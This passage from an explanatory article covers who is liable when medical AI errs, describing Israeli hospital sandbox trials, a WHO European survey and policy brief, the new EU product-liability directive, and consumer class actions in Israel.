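The Health Ministry is already testing systems with more independence. In July 2026 the ministry and the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that funds technology, launched a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test products under supervision before permanent rules exist. Blizovsky's *Can an Algorithm Decide Without a Doctor?* (2026) describes three trials, at Beilinson, Ichilov and Hadassah hospitals. At Beilinson, pregnant women scan themselves at home with an ultrasound device made by the Israeli company Pulsenmore. The trial will test whether AI can analyse routine scans and identify those a doctor needs to see. The other two systems help manage heart failure and estimate a baby's weight before birth.

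Blizovsky asks who is responsible if the AI wrongly decides that no doctor needs to see a scan. The medical association's rules don't provide an answer, because they require AI to support doctors' decisions, not make them. The sandbox is a sensible place to look for an answer, since the hospitals know who is taking part and can follow them up. But it covers three specialised systems, not the general chatbots that people already use at home.

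### Other countries have the same gap

Few other countries in the World Health Organization's European Region, which includes Israel, have settled the question either. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that 50 of the region's 53 member states answered between June 2024 and March 2025. According to WHO, only 8% have liability standards for AI in health, which would be four countries, while 86% see legal uncertainty as the main barrier to using it.

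*Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region*, a WHO policy brief of November 2026, explains why patients struggle to get compensation. According to its abstract in Latest Health News (2026), the complexity of AI makes it hard for patients to prove fault and causation, and it is often uncertain whether the manufacturer, the clinician or the institution is responsible. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, addresses part of this problem by explicitly treating software as a product and making it easier to prove a defect in technically complex cases. Israel isn't bound by the directive, but if Avner lived in Germany and used a chatbot released after that date, he wouldn't have to argue about whether it was a product.

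Israelis may also be able to sue under Israel's Consumer Protection Law, which forbids businesses to mislead customers and is often used for class actions. A claim that a company misled the public about safety depends mainly on what the company told people and what it knew, so the court doesn't have to determine when a particular tumour spread. Such a class action might succeed against a chatbot company where a single patient's claim would fail, although each patient would probably receive far less.
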